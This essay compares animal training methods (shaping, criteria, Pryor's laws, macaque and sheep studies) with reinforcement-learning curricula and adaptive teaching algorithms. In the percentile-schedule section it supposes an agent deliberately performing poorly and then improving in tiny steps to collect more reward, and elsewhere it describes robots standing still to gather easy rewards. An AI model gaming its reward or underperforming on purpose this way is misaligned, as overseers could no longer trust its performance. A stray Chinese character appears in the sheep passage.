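# What professional animal training suggests about curricula and rewards for AI agents

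## Shaping in animals and in reinforcement learning

In modern zoos and aquariums, trainers teach animals mostly with rewards. They wait for or coax something close to the behaviour they want, reward it with food or play, and then require a little more. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries things out and adjusts itself according to a numerical score called the reward. Trainers and reinforcement learning researchers both have to decide which tasks to set, in what order, and which behaviour to reward.

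### A dolphin and a pole

Dolphins and robots have both learned to jump through shaping, so a jump can illustrate most of the vocabulary. *It Takes More Than Fish* (Kuczaj and Xitco, 2002) describes how a dolphin's training typically starts with a target pole. At first the trainer rewards the dolphin for coming into the general area of the pole, then only for touching it. Next the trainer moves the pole and rewards the dolphin only for staying in contact with it. Once the dolphin follows reliably, the trainer raises the pole through the air, and the dolphin jumps to follow it.

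The trainer gives the fish as reinforcement, a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent. Reinforcement is defined by this effect, whatever the trainer intended, so a fish reinforces nothing in a dolphin that has just eaten its fill. Kuczaj and Xitco recall an experiment by the psychologist David Premack, who gave rats a drinking tube and a running wheel that worked only after the rat had licked the tube. Thirsty rats drank and left the wheel alone. Rats that were not thirsty licked the tube, ran until the wheel stopped, and licked again, so running was their reward for drinking.

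The criterion is the level of performance that currently earns reinforcement. It can apply to a behaviour's duration as well as its form. AZA/AAZK's *Animal Training Terms & Definitions*, a glossary for zoo and aquarium staff, gives the example of a bald ibis that must stay at its post for two seconds at first and eventually for thirty. Each time the criterion rises, the old behaviour goes into extinction, the weakening of a learned behaviour when it is no longer reinforced. Extinction is uneven. The glossary lists an "extinction burst", in which the animal at first performs the unreinforced behaviour more often, and a relapse in which a behaviour extinguished long ago returns while a newer one is being extinguished.

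Shaping means reinforcing successive approximations to a target behaviour and ceasing to reinforce the earlier ones. It depends on variation, since the trainer can reinforce a better attempt only if the animal happens to make one. It also depends on the size of the steps. In *How to Teach Animals* (1951), the psychologist B. F. Skinner explained how to teach a dog to touch a cupboard handle with its nose by rewarding first any movement, then turning towards the cupboard, then approaching it. He warned that if the trainer withholds the reward too long, the dog may stop facing the cupboard, and the trainer must go back to that step.

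Trainers have mostly learned such things by feel, and measurements are rare. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* (Fernandez, 2020) reports some from a Texas zoo whose sheep fled from people. One ewe, Fauna, had learned to stand within 1.5 metres of the trainer. For two sessions the trainer tried to go straight from there to feeding her by hand, but she generally walked away. When the人 steps were taken one at a time, she progressed to accepting a brush, in 29 of the last 30 trials. Another result in the paper is a reason not to put too much faith in shaping. A ram, Oatis, got a piece of food every 15 seconds whatever he did, and by the third such session he was completing 90 to 100 per cent of the steps, including brushing. Fernandez is unsure why, and suggests that the food may have reduced his fear. Shaping may matter more when the animal has to learn something new,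 such as a dolphin that has never followed a pole out of the water, than when a sheep has to stand still, which it already knows how to do.

So far the pole prompts the dolphin's jump. To get a jump on request, the trainer adds a cue, usually a gesture, and rewards only the jumps that follow it. When the dolphin jumps on the cue and not otherwise, the jump is under stimulus control. Trainers can then join finished behaviours into a sequence, which is called chaining. Kuczaj and Xitco's example is a sea lion that dives in, swims the length of the pool, props itself on the edge and roars at the crowd. In forward chaining, the trainer teaches the dive first. In backward chaining, the trainer teaches the roar first, reasoning that the behaviour next to the reward is the easiest to remember and stays next to it as the chain grows. Marine mammal trainers mostly work backwards, though Kuczaj and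 Xitco report that the laboratory evidence that this order works better has weakened.

### The same jump for a robot

Put a four-legged robot in the dolphin's place. The learning system is the agent. Many times a second it receives an observation (joint angles, speeds, tilt), and its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, turns that observation into a target angle for each motor. Back come a new observation and a reward. Learning consists of adjusting the policy to raise the expected total over the whole attempt,

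$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} R_t\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $R_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A robot learns almost nothing about jumping if its only reward is the obvious one, given for each successful jump. Atanassov, Ding and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping*. The robot gets no reward for a partial jump, and to get off the ground it must first squat and then push hard, which random movements hardly ever produce. Such a reward is called sparse because it comes only when a long task is complete, so a beginner almost never receives it. Meanwhile, the robot can safely collect small rewards by standing in place. If the task is to reach a point some way off, the robot may learn to walk or crawl there because that is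 easier than jumping.

They used a curriculum, a choice and order of tasks leading to the target task. The robot learned to jump on the spot, then forwards and diagonally, then onto and over obstacles. In the later stages, the program widened the range of distances or raised the obstacles as robots succeeded, and it moved failing robots back to easier ground, much as Skinner told dog owners to do. It also sent some robots back to flat-ground jumps so that they would keep that skill. The real robot jumped 90 centimetres forward.

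In a much older paper, *Training and Tracking in Robotics* (1985), Selfridge, Sutton and Barto measured how much training the order of tasks can save. They simulated a cart on a short track with a pole hinged upright on top. The program could only push the cart left or right with a fixed force, and the only feedback came when the pole fell or the cart hit the end of the track. They counted failures until the program kept the pole up for 10,000 time steps, a little over three minutes.

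| Target task | Failures when starting on the target | Failures when starting on an easier task, all stages added |
|---|---|---|
| Track of 2 m instead of 4.8 m | more than 250 | 82 |
| Pole two-thirds the length and mass | 119 | 73 |
| Pole ten times as heavy | 86 | 88 |

For the short track, training first at 4.8, 4 and 3 metres cut failures by two-thirds. For the heavy pole, training first with a light pole did not reduce total failures. A program that had already mastered the light pole needed only 20 more failures to learn the heavy one, which helps anyone who has such a program, but learning the light pole had taken 68. An easier task is worth setting first only if it can be learned with few enough failures and is close enough to the target task. The 1985 results don't provide a way to tell in advance which tasks meet those conditions.

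### Two methods under one name

Another way to deal with a sparse reward is to add more rewards. In *Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning*, Olsen, Pettersen and Alexis (2025) rewarded their robot once per vertical jump, according to how close its highest point came to the requested height. They added a second reward, based on the robot's predicted peak height, which the program could calculate continuously while the robot was still rising. The prediction is possible because the robot moves like any thrown object after take-off: at height $h$ with upward speed $v$, it will peak at about $h + v^2/2g$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity.

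Machine learning researchers call this reward shaping, but it differs from what the dolphin trainer does. The trainer changes which behaviour earns the fish, so touching the pole may earn a fish one day and nothing the next. Reward shaping keeps the task's own reward and adds others to it. For the dolphin, that would mean a small fish for approaching the pole, another for touching it, another for following it, and a bucketful for the jump, with all of these rewards still available at the end of training. The dolphin might then get plenty of fish by touching the pole repeatedly without ever jumping, much as the robot stands still and collects small, safe rewards.

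Trainers' shaping is therefore more like a curriculum, because in both the learner masters an easy version of the task that is then no longer enough. The likeness is imperfect, and in practice engineers mix the methods. Atanassov and colleagues gave each stage of their curriculum its own set of rewards. Olsen and colleagues trained horizontal jumps directly, without the vertical jump that earlier work had needed as a first stage, and their robot jumped up to 1.25 metres. Their result shows that enough extra rewards, together with well-chosen starting positions, can replace a sequence of lessons. The longer distance does not prove that their method is better, because their robot was a different machine, built for jumping.

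Reinforcement learning took the word "shaping" from animal training and later gave it a second meaning. In Skinner's early experiments, rats pressed levers for food delivered by an apparatus. Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, dates the first shaping by hand to 1943, when Skinner and two students taught a pigeon to bowl a small wooden ball at toy pins in a Minneapolis flour mill. The word first appeared in print in *How to Teach Animals*, where Skinner compared the trainer to a sculptor with a lump of clay. The article made teaching a dog to dance sound easy, although Peterson thinks Skinner had probably never tried it. The magazine *Look* sent a reporter with a Dalmatian, and within twenty minutes Skinner had taught the dog to run up a wall. Machine learning adopted the practice before the word. In 1985, Selfridge and colleagues wrote of "training" by a graded series of tasks.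 *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) adopted both the method and its name, with a model of successive approximation running on a mobile robot. A year later, Randløv and Alstrøm credited behavioural psychology with the idea in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, applied the word to extra rewards and worked out which of them leave the best policy unchanged. Konidaris and Barto (2005), in *Autonomous Shaping*, found the word used both for making a task gradually harder and for adding rewards. The second sense had become more common in reinforcement learning by 2009, when Knox and Stone needed a footnote in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* to explain that they meant Skinner's.

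### Where the correspondence is loose

Most of the other terms pair off too, with some play in every joint.

| Animal training | Reinforcement learning | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcer | Reward | A fish works only while the dolphin wants it. The reward is a number, and the agent cannot have its fill of it. |
| Criterion | The condition for a reward, or for promotion to a harder task | The trainer judges by eye and can relent. The program applies the condition exactly as written. |
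| Shaping | Curriculum | The trainer mainly changes what earns the fish. A curriculum often changes the task or the surroundings as well. |
| Extinction | Learning after a reward disappears | The standard account of an agent contains no burst of extra effort and no return of old habits. |
| Cue | A command within the observation | The robot gets a clean 0 or 1 for "jump". The dolphin must learn which differences between two trainers' gestures to ignore. |
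| Backward chaining | Starting attempts near the goal | The sea lion still has to get to the edge of the pool. A simulator can put the agent there. |

Engineers can reset, copy and inspect a learning agent in ways that trainers can't with an animal. Atanassov and colleagues got their robot past the stage of standing still by starting some attempts in mid-air, at a random height and with a random upward speed, so that it received rewards for being airborne before it knew how to get off the ground. Engineers can also save a policy, load it into the next stage, and return to the saved version if that stage goes badly, whereas a trainer who has spoiled a behaviour has to teach it again to an animal that remembers the bad sessions. Engineers can print every number in a policy, even if the numbers are hard to interpret. A dolphin trainer has to guess from the animal's behaviour whether it is confused,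 frightened or full.

Animal trainers also have far fewer trials to work with than people who train robots in simulation. Fauna's training took 99 sessions of ten trials, fewer than a thousand trials, in a study that ran for nearly a year at one to three sessions a week. Simulators run thousands of robots at once, and millions of trials are common. Trainers also cannot make up the difference by making failure worse for the animal. Kuczaj and Xitco report that most marine mammals get their full daily ration however they perform, and that their trainers do not use punishment.

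But animals can already do a lot before training begins. A newly rescued dolphin will often come over to look when a trainer slaps a fish on the water, which gives the trainer a first behaviour to reward. Skinner thought that even a beginner could teach a dog to touch a cupboard handle in five minutes. The pole-balancing program, by contrast, started with a table of 162 situations and no information about what to do in any of them. Some of the ways trainers economise may therefore depend on what animals have evolved to do, and be of little help with an agent that starts from nothing.

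Several of these limits come from working in the physical world and have little to do with being an animal. Olsen and colleagues added rewards for soft landings because jumping can break a physical robot. Knox and Stone developed their method for agents whose mistakes have serious consequences, such as a self-driving car, which cannot be left to learn by hitting barriers.

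## Training zoo and research animals for veterinary care

A vet who needs blood from a monkey can anaesthetise it, hold it down, or have someone train it to offer a leg. Restraint frightens the animal and can injure staff, and anaesthetics are also risky, so many zoos and primate laboratories now prefer training. Mistakes in training can leave an animal with bad memories of vets, and it may then take longer to train, so careful trainers write out the steps beforehand in a "shaping plan".

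### A plan for six macaques

Suriya-Arunroj, Chimngam and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioral Training in First-Generation Long-Tailed Macaques*, describe a series of such plans and how six monkeys fared with them. The researchers worked at Thailand's national primate research centre but used methods that zoos share, and they recommend the programme to zoos and sanctuaries. The monkeys came from areas where wild macaques and people are in conflict, and the species is reputed to be fearful and hard to train.

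| Stage | What the monkey had to do | Sessions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the trainer and following a target | Take food from a hand and a syringe, touch a metal clip, stay beside one | 5, in a group |
| Saliva sample | Chew a sugared rope | 1–3 (one monkey never did) |
| Leg and needle | Hold out a leg and stay calm for the needle | 3–25 |
| Collar and pole | Let the trainer hook a pole to its collar and lead it out of the cage | 4–16 |
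| Chair | Sit in a special chair while the trainer closes a plate round its neck | 1–45 |
| Repeated blood samples | Sit there for up to two hours with a catheter in a vein | 1–3 |

The trainer first sounded a clicker while feeding the monkeys, until they associated the click with food. Early on, the trainer also fed them from a syringe, partly to get them used to syringes before needles were attached. To teach a monkey to offer its leg, the trainer first rewarded it for touching a target with its foot. Next, the monkey had to let the trainer hold its ankle for a few seconds, and then stay calm while a capped needle touched its leg. The trainer used a real needle only after these steps, first for vitamin injections and later to draw blood.

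Trainers considered a behaviour learned when the monkey could repeat it 20 times in one session without signs of fear, such as alarm calls, scratching itself, retreating to the back of the cage or trying to bite. For needles, it was enough for the monkey to accept them calmly three times. If the monkey could no longer do a step or could not manage the next one, the trainer went back to the previous stage. Sessions often started slightly below the level the monkey had last reached and typically ended with a few successes at its newest level. They lasted about eight minutes on average and took place about three days a week.

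This is much like the rule for moving the jumping robots between tasks. A computer could apply most of it, as programs already do with laboratory mice, but the computer would also have to recognise when a monkey is frightened.

The six monkeys differed so much that a fixed timetable would have suited none of them. A male called Storm was the fastest to hold out his leg, within three sessions, but the slowest to accept the chair, which took him 45. A female called Christmas entered the chair calmly at the first attempt, but in three months of trying she never chewed the rope and only licked it or untwisted it into strings. Food alone was not enough for four of the six. They would not offer a leg until the trainer had used a movable cage wall to reduce their space, so that a foot touched the target by accident and earned a treat.

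The team found a more serious problem after the training was over, when it measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the blood samples. Cortisol had fallen over successive sessions of single blood draws. But during the long sessions in the chair it rose by about 11 nanograms per millilitre every quarter of an hour in the males and 24 in the females. After an hour the females' cortisol was close to the level found in anaesthetised monkeys, although they were still sitting quietly. The females had passed the chair stage in about a tenth as many sessions as the males. The criterion for passing counted only visible signs of fear, and the females may have put up with the chair without showing any. Suriya-Arunroj and colleagues now want cortisol included in the criterion, although they note that it can also rise with pleasant excitement.

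### Pryor's ten laws

Going back a step and finishing on a success are both old advice. Karen Pryor, a former head dolphin trainer at Sea Life Park in Hawaii, included them in the ten laws of shaping in her popular book *Don't Shoot the Dog* (1984). Zookeepers learn them too. *The Shaping Police* (2012), a set of slides from the American Association of Zoo Keepers, goes through Pryor's laws with examples such as a zebra learning to open its mouth.

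| Law, in brief | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| 1. Raise the criterion in small steps | Behaviour that breaks down, or bad habits such as a horse refusing jumps |
| 2. Train one aspect of a behaviour at a time | An animal that can't tell why it got no reward |
| 3. Reward only some correct responses before raising the criterion | An animal that gives up the first time no reward comes |
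| 4. Relax the old criteria when adding a new one | Scolding an animal for lapses that would soon pass |
| 5. Plan ahead for sudden progress | Holding back a fast learner for want of a next step |
| 6. Keep to one trainer per behaviour | Lost rewards while the animal adjusts to someone else's standards |
| 7. If one procedure fails, try another | Sticking to a method out of habit |
| 8. Don't interrupt a session needlessly | Punishing whatever the animal was doing right at the time |
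| 9. If a behaviour deteriorates, go back through the early steps | A long struggle to recover the whole behaviour at once |
| 10. Stop while things are going well | A tired or stressed animal |

Pryor thinks the size of a step should depend on what the animal already does in training, even if it is capable of more. A horse that clears two-foot fences with a foot to spare is ready for some fences of two and a half feet. Raising all of them to three feet is risky, even if the same horse jumps four-foot fences in its own pasture, because it has not yet learned that it must now jump higher to earn the reward. The steps can be very small. *The Integration of Veterinary Medicine and Behavioral Management* (Toscano, Hart and Malinowski, 2024) describes how staff at an American research colony taught male pigtail macaques to stay in one spot while someone shut a door between them and their group.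 The trainers first rewarded a male for staying put while they handled the keys, then while they unlocked the door, then while they closed it partway.

Trainers teach one aspect of a behavior at a time because a single reward can't carry two pieces of information. Suppose a trainer wants a dolphin to make a big splash in a certain direction. If she withholds the fish once because the splash was too small and the next time because it went the wrong way, the dolphin can't tell which mistake it made. A reinforcement learning agent has a similar problem when engineers add several aims into one reward, because it receives only the total, but it has far more trials in which to sort them out.

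Trainers need to lower their standards when conditions change because old skills often get worse for a while in new surroundings. Dolphin trainers call this "new tank syndrome". A dolphin that has just moved seems to have forgotten everything, but recovers once it is used to the place. If a behaviour has really deteriorated, the trainer runs quickly through the whole original training sequence, giving a reward or two at each level. Pryor's colleagues called this going back to kindergarten, and at Sea Life Park it often took only ten or fifteen minutes. In AAZK's example, an animal no longer kneels properly on cue, so the keeper rewards it for lowering its head, then for bending one leg, then two, and then for lowering its weight.

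Pryor wrote that some of the laws of shaping came from psychology laboratories. Others had never been formally studied, as far as she knew, but she said anyone who had done a lot of shaping would recognise them as valid.

In *The 10 Laws of Shaping Revisited*, the dog trainer Lori Chamberland explains how she and Pryor later rewrote the list, dropping two of the laws. They removed the sixth, on keeping to one trainer, partly because zoos and shelters can find it hard to follow. They removed the third because their own academy was by then teaching the opposite, which is to reward every correct response at the current level. Some trainers were withholding rewards on purpose to provoke the burst of harder effort that comes with extinction. Chamberland objects that this frustrates animals, slows their learning and can make them aggressive. She may well be right, but she cites no trial comparing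 the two methods.

Gragnanello, Paranhos da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Reinforcement Training in Captive Wild Mammals*, a review of 46 studies, also worry that unpredictable rewards make some animals anxious. Yet in one of those studies, researchers used such rewards with six lionesses and collected about 650 blood samples and 750 vaginal swabs over 18 months. The lionesses cooperated despite any problems with the third law.

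### What the studies can and can't show

Pryor's own mistake is a good reason not to rely on trainers' impressions. She was once convinced she had taught two porpoises to jump at a hand signal. A visiting scientist with a stopwatch told her they were jumping every 29 seconds, whether or not she gave the signal. She had been giving it at such regular intervals that the porpoises had learned the timing instead.

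Young (2002), in *Uncloaking the Magician*, complained that most publications on training were either "how to train" or "our experience of training" pieces. He listed 20 things that trainers could record at every session, from the animal's age to the delay before the reward, and estimated that separating their effects would take about 400 animals of each species. Zoos might reach that number for chimpanzees if they pooled their records with laboratories, but not for many other exotic animals. He thought that experiments on training would probably not be possible.

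Fernandez and Martin (2022), in *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo*, found that reward-based handling had become common in zoos, but only a handful of publications had examined its effects empirically. These included studies of antelopes learning to enter crates for blood draws and giraffes learning to stand for X-rays, and all of them compared behaviour before and after training.

A before-and-after comparison is enough to show that something in those 18 months worked, because untrained lionesses do not volunteer for blood tests. But it can't show which part worked, because the training combined food, small steps, a familiar person and a lot of time, and any one of these might have produced most of the change. Testing Pryor's first law, for instance, would require training comparable animals, some with small steps and others with large ones.

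The petting-zoo sheep study comes closer than most, because Fernandez recorded the shaping step by step. He finished collecting the data in 2001, before Young dismissed experiments, but did not publish until 2020. A ram named Oatis let people brush him once he was getting free food. He stopped completing most of the steps when the food stopped and completed them again when it resumed, so the food mattered even though he did not have to earn it.

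The same free food had very little effect on the ewe Fauna and her son Forrest. In ten sessions, Fauna ate the food thrown to her on only about 10 per cent of trials. An animal that won't eat near people can't learn to approach them for food. Fauna did want the trainer to go away, so he began by using that as the reward. Whenever she moved towards him, he clicked and walked off. She was soon moving towards him on 90 per cent of trials.

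The trainer then alternated the criterion between standing within 3 metres and within 1.5 metres of him. Fauna typically came only as close as the current criterion required. This is the study's best evidence that the consequences were controlling her behaviour, since a sheep that was merely getting used to people should have drifted closer regardless of the criterion. Once she was eating most of the food thrown to her, the trainer made food the reward, because he couldn't brush her and walk away at the same time. Forrest was in the enclosure throughout but got no such training, and by the end he was keeping his distance from both of them.

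Still, this evidence comes from one trained sheep and one comparison animal, her yearling son, whom she tended to block from people. The difference between Oatis and the other two is also hard to interpret, because he was alone during sessions and had no companions running away. The study also gives little support to the first law. The big jump to hand-feeding failed, but the trainer tried it for only two sessions. The small steps that followed took 20 sessions of ever closer approaches and three more of hand-feeding. A few more sessions of the big jump might have worked too, or might have put her off altogether.

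A few other studies have recorded shaping in similar detail, with a goat, a porcupine and some bottlenose dolphins, but most research on captive wild mammals has not. Gragnanello and colleagues reviewed 46 studies published between 2014 and August 2024. Of these, 35 described the rewards, but only 12 mentioned filming the sessions, and eight had a single animal. Only 17 were about the effects of training. The other 29 used training for something else, such as an ultrasound scan.

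The findings on stress were mixed. Cortisol did not change noticeably with training in bonobos, orangutans or Indian rhinoceroses, and in jaguars it seemed to rise and then fall. The clearest result came from grizzly bears, where cortisol was too low to detect in animals trained to present a limb for blood sampling but averaged about 80 nanograms per millilitre in those under chemical restraint. This is a good reason to train bears instead of drugging them, but it doesn't help a trainer choose between training methods.

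The published record probably also makes training look easier than it is. Gragnanello and colleagues point out that negative and inconclusive results often go unpublished. Published figures can also cover only the animals that did well. The male pigtail macaques took an average of eight sessions to learn to let someone shut the door, but that average covers only the 13 of 20 males who had learned it; the other seven were still in training. In Thailand, the six macaques were the first of about 30 to pass a temperament test, which included learning to touch a target. They needed at most 45 sessions to get used to the chair, compared with a maximum of 85 for rhesus macaques in an earlier study, and Suriya-Arunroj and colleagues say the selection may explain the difference.

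Ordinary zoos may have worse results that go unrecorded. Brando and Norman (2023), in *Handling and Training of Wild Animals*, report that much of the literature comes from research facilities, and that keepers often see reward training as something to do when there is time. They want trainers to write detailed plans and monitor the outcomes. A keeper who has no written plan and gives up on training an animal is unlikely to publish the failure.

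## Automated teachers for mice and simulated agents

The macaque trainers moved a monkey to the next step after 20 repetitions in one session without signs of fear. Their rule for going back a step was less exact, and it isn't obvious why they required 20 repetitions. To automate the training, someone has to specify both rules exactly. Researchers can then compare different rules, which is hard to do with a trainer's judgement.

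### A criterion that follows the animal

Behaviour analysts, psychologists in the tradition of Skinner, have had one such rule for half a century. It is called the percentile schedule, and Platt's *Percentile Reinforcement* (1973) put it forward as a way to study shaping experimentally. The trainer compares each attempt with the animal's own recent attempts and rewards it if it ranks high enough. Two numbers define the schedule: $m$, how many recent attempts to compare with, and $w$, the share of attempts to reward. A new attempt earns a reward if it beats the $k$-th lowest of the last $m$, where

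$$k = (m+1)(1-w).$$

With $m = 9$ and $w = 0.3$, $k$ is 7. Suppose a trainer is teaching an ibis to stay at its post, and its last nine stays, in order of length, were 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11 and 14 seconds. The seventh shortest is 9, so the next stay earns food if it lasts longer than 9 seconds. That stay then replaces the oldest one in the list.

The formula works because, as long as the bird's behaviour isn't changing, a new stay ranked with the previous nine is equally likely to take any of the ten places. Three of those places are above the seventh-lowest old stay, so the bird earns food three times in ten, whether it is a beginner or an expert. If it improves, it earns food more often until the better stays fill the list and the criterion rises. If it gets worse, the criterion falls, so the schedule needs no separate rule for returning to an easier one.

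*Shaping in the 21st century* (Galbicka, 1994) recommended percentile schedules for use outside the laboratory because they would hold different trainers to the same standard and still adjust to each learner. They also avoid a problem with the simpler rule of rewarding only personal bests. *K-Schedules Meet Precision Measurement* (2020), which discusses precision teaching, a method of building up people's speed at a skill, warns that this rule makes rewards very scarce. For example, a learner who isn't improving has only a one in 100 chance of setting a record on the hundredth attempt.

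The schedule suits behaviour that a trainer can rank, such as stays of different lengths, but accepting a needle is closer to all or nothing. The formula also doesn't help anyone choose $w$. In the long run, the schedule rewards the same 30 per cent of attempts at every level of skill, so it depends on the animal repeating whatever has just earned food. An agent trained to maximise its total reward might find a way to earn more. Once it had reached its limit, it could perform poorly for nine attempts and then improve again in tiny steps, nearly all of which would earn a reward.

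A percentile schedule bases the size of each step on the animal's recent behaviour, whereas Pryor's first law is to keep the steps small. Eckerman, Hienz and colleagues tested that law in *Shaping the location of a pigeon's peck* (1980) by training the same behaviour with steps of different sizes. They gave pigeons grain for pecking at particular places in an area ten inches wide, and moved the rewarded place back and forth across it. Steps of every size from half an inch to three inches worked. Larger steps moved the pecking further, and quick steps were about as effective as slow ones.

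Small steps were unnecessary here. But a pigeon can already peck anywhere within ten inches, and if its pecks are scattered, some will land in the new place even after a large move. The result fits Pryor's advice to judge a step's size by what the animal already does in training. Distance in inches is only a rough guide to that.

### When "advance when ready" fails

Many tasks are all-or-nothing. A dog that has to roll, fetch and sit gets no reward until it does all three in order. *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior* (Tong, Murthy and Reddy, 2025) models such tasks with two programs, a student and a teacher.

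The student must take $N$ correct actions in a row. One wrong action ends the attempt without a reward. Its chance of getting action $i$ right is

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_i + \varepsilon_i)}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the student's fixed innate bias, which expresses how likely it is to take the right action before training. The learned part, $q_i$, starts at zero and rises with reward. A student that chooses at random among $K$ actions, only one of them correct, has a bias of $-\log(K-1)$.

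The teacher can require only the first action for a reward, or the first two, and so on up to all $N$. After every few attempts, it raises or lowers the requirement by one action or leaves it unchanged. Much like an animal trainer, it has only a list of successes and failures to go on, with no information about the student's biases or how fast the student learns.

If a task requires ten actions, each with a bias of −2, an untrained student gets any one of them right about 12 per cent of the time, and all ten about 6 times in ten billion. At one attempt a second, it would take more than fifty years, on average, to earn its first reward. A student that already performs nine of the actions reliably would need an average of only eight or nine attempts to get the tenth right.

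The obvious teacher adds an action whenever the student's success rate passes a threshold, and never removes one. Tong and colleagues found that this works well unless the student's bias is below about −1.7, which corresponds to a 15 per cent chance of getting a new action right. Below that it fails consistently, and the change is abrupt, with a student at −1.5 completing the curriculum and one at −1.8 stalling.

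The failures come from extinction. Each time the student takes a correct action, it adjusts that action's value towards whatever came next:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + \alpha\,(r_i + \bar{q}_{i+1} - q_i),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $r_i$ is any reward received at once, and $\bar{q}_{i+1}$ is the value the student can expect from the following step. Tong, Iyer and colleagues, in *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior*, the preprint of 2023, set the learning rate at 0.1 and the reward at 10, which is enough to follow what happens to a student with a bias of −2.

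Suppose the student has learned five actions and the teacher now requires six. The fifth action used to bring a reward of 10, but now it leads only to the sixth, whose value is still zero. The value of the fifth action therefore drops by a tenth each time the student performs it, and has typically fallen by more than half by the time the student first gets the sixth right. That first success raises the chance of a correct sixth action only from 12 to 27 per cent. Meanwhile, the loss of value spreads back from the fifth action to the fourth, and then to the third. If this goes on long enough, the student starts to fail at the beginning of the sequence and hardly ever reaches the sixth action.

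With a higher bias, the student succeeds soon enough for a wave of reinforcement to travel back along the same path and undo the damage. The 15 per cent threshold comes from a simulation with particular settings, and there is no reason to expect the same threshold for a dog.

The order of teaching also matters in this model. The teacher uses forward chaining, so each promotion removes the reward from an action the student has just learned. In backward chaining, the last action keeps its reward. By the same equation, a student that failed at a new first action would not reach the later actions on that attempt, so their values would not change. This is a point in favour of the marine mammal trainers' habit of working backwards, provided the trainer can start the animal partway through the sequence.

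### A rule for going back

Tong and colleagues used a planning program to find out what a good teacher would do. The program simulates many possible students (5,000 in the preprint) with different biases, learning rates and learned values. After each batch of attempts, it gives more weight to those whose successes and failures would match the real student's, tests possible future lessons on them, and uses the results to choose the next difficulty level.

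The planner repeatedly returned to easier levels before making the task harder again. When the early actions began to weaken, it quickly lowered the difficulty and kept it low until the student had relearned them. It could train students with a bias of −2, which the advance-only teacher could not. But it needs a great deal of computation, and planning became impractical for a bias of −3.

Tong and colleagues therefore looked for a simpler rule that would do the same job. Their rule uses the student's recent success rate and the change in that rate since the last decision. The teacher makes the task harder when the rate is high, leaves it unchanged when the rate is lower but rising, and makes it easier when the rate is falling. The recent success rate is a running average that gives more weight to the latest attempts. More sophisticated estimates made little difference, which helps anyone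 who has to track success by hand.

Psychologists already used "staircase" procedures, which lower the difficulty when success drops below a fixed threshold. The invented cases below use a threshold of 50 per cent to show how the adaptive rule differs.

| Student's recent success rate | Advance-only teacher | Staircase | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 per cent, steady | Harder | Harder | Harder |
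| 30 per cent, up from 20 | Same level | Easier | Same level |
| 60 per cent, down from 80 | Same level | Same level | Easier |

The second student is performing badly but learning, and a staircase would interrupt that learning. The third still succeeds more often than not, but extinction may have begun. Pryor's advice to go back when a behaviour deteriorates is closer to the adaptive rule than to the staircase.

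On the sequence task, the adaptive rule did about as well as the planner. For students with low biases, it clearly beat the advance-only teacher and four earlier algorithms that assign whichever task the student is improving at fastest. In another version, the teacher could also change its step size. When the task was hard, it first made the steps smaller and then raised the difficulty smoothly. Very small steps also waste time, because the teacher has to check the student's performance after each one, so Pryor's first law needs a lower limit on step size as well as an upper one.

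Tong and colleagues then tried the rule on a more realistic problem, following a scent trail. The student was now a neural network that steered a simulated animal along a winding trail with a gap in it and received a reward only at the far end. The task had six levels of difficulty, with trails from 10 to 100 units long in the preprint. Students that started on the hardest level never earned a reward in about 1,000 rounds of training. Those with the adaptive teacher learned to follow the trail and to search in widening loops at the gap until they found the scent again.

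The adaptive teacher did better than one that chose levels at random and modestly better than the advance-only teacher. Students of the advance-only teacher also learned the task, but they forgot more along the way and spent longer at the top level. This comparison is based on five runs. A second task, in which the student had to find the source of an airborne scent from occasional whiffs, gave a similar ranking over 15 runs.

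The preprint and the published paper both give the threshold as −1.7 and state that the adaptive rule needed no further tuning after the sequence task. However, an appendix to the preprint by Tong and colleagues gives a different, hand-tuned rule for the two scent tasks. It made the task harder when success was above 70 per cent and not falling, and easier when success was below 65 per cent and falling. This rule is partly a staircase, since it has a lower threshold. The scent results are therefore good evidence for returning to an easier level when a student's performance is falling, but weaker evidence that one ready-made rule will suit every task.

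### Teaching the parts first

A trainer can also teach the parts of a task separately and combine them later. *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2024) calculates how much time this saves in a model simple enough to analyse with statistical physics.

The student has to learn several component skills, each a rule for choosing between two answers to a complicated stimulus, and how much weight to give each component in its decision. A mouse might need to combine the pitch of a sound with the position of a light, and give the pitch more weight. The student earns a reward only if it gives $T$ correct answers in a row. Random guessing achieves this on average once in $2^T$ tries, so the time needed to learn a single component grows roughly as $2^{T-2}/(T-2)$.

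For a task with two components, Lee and colleagues' approximations make it possible to compare the time needed to learn the whole task directly with the time needed to learn one component alone:

$$\frac{t_{\text{direct}}}{t_{\text{one}}} \approx \frac{1}{(v_1 v_1^*)^2 + (v_2 v_2^*)^2}.$$

The $v$'s are the student's initial weights on the components, and the $v^*$'s are the correct weights. In each pair, the squares of the two weights add up to 1.

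If the components should count equally and the student already treats them equally, each product is one half and the ratio is 2. Teaching the parts first then gains little or nothing, because learning the components one after the other also takes about twice as long as learning one, and the student still has to learn to combine them. If the correct weights are instead 0.97 and 0.26 and the student starts with them swapped, each product is about a quarter and the ratio rises to 8. Teaching the parts first still takes about twice as long as learning one component, plus a fairly short time for combining them.

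Starting with the whole task is slow in the second case because the student mostly ignores the component that matters, so that component has little influence on its answers and rewards teach the student little about it. Separate lessons remove the distraction. They help most when the student starts by attending to the wrong thing and must get many answers right before each reward. If the student needs only a few right answers, or already attends to the right things, a trainer may as well start with the whole task.

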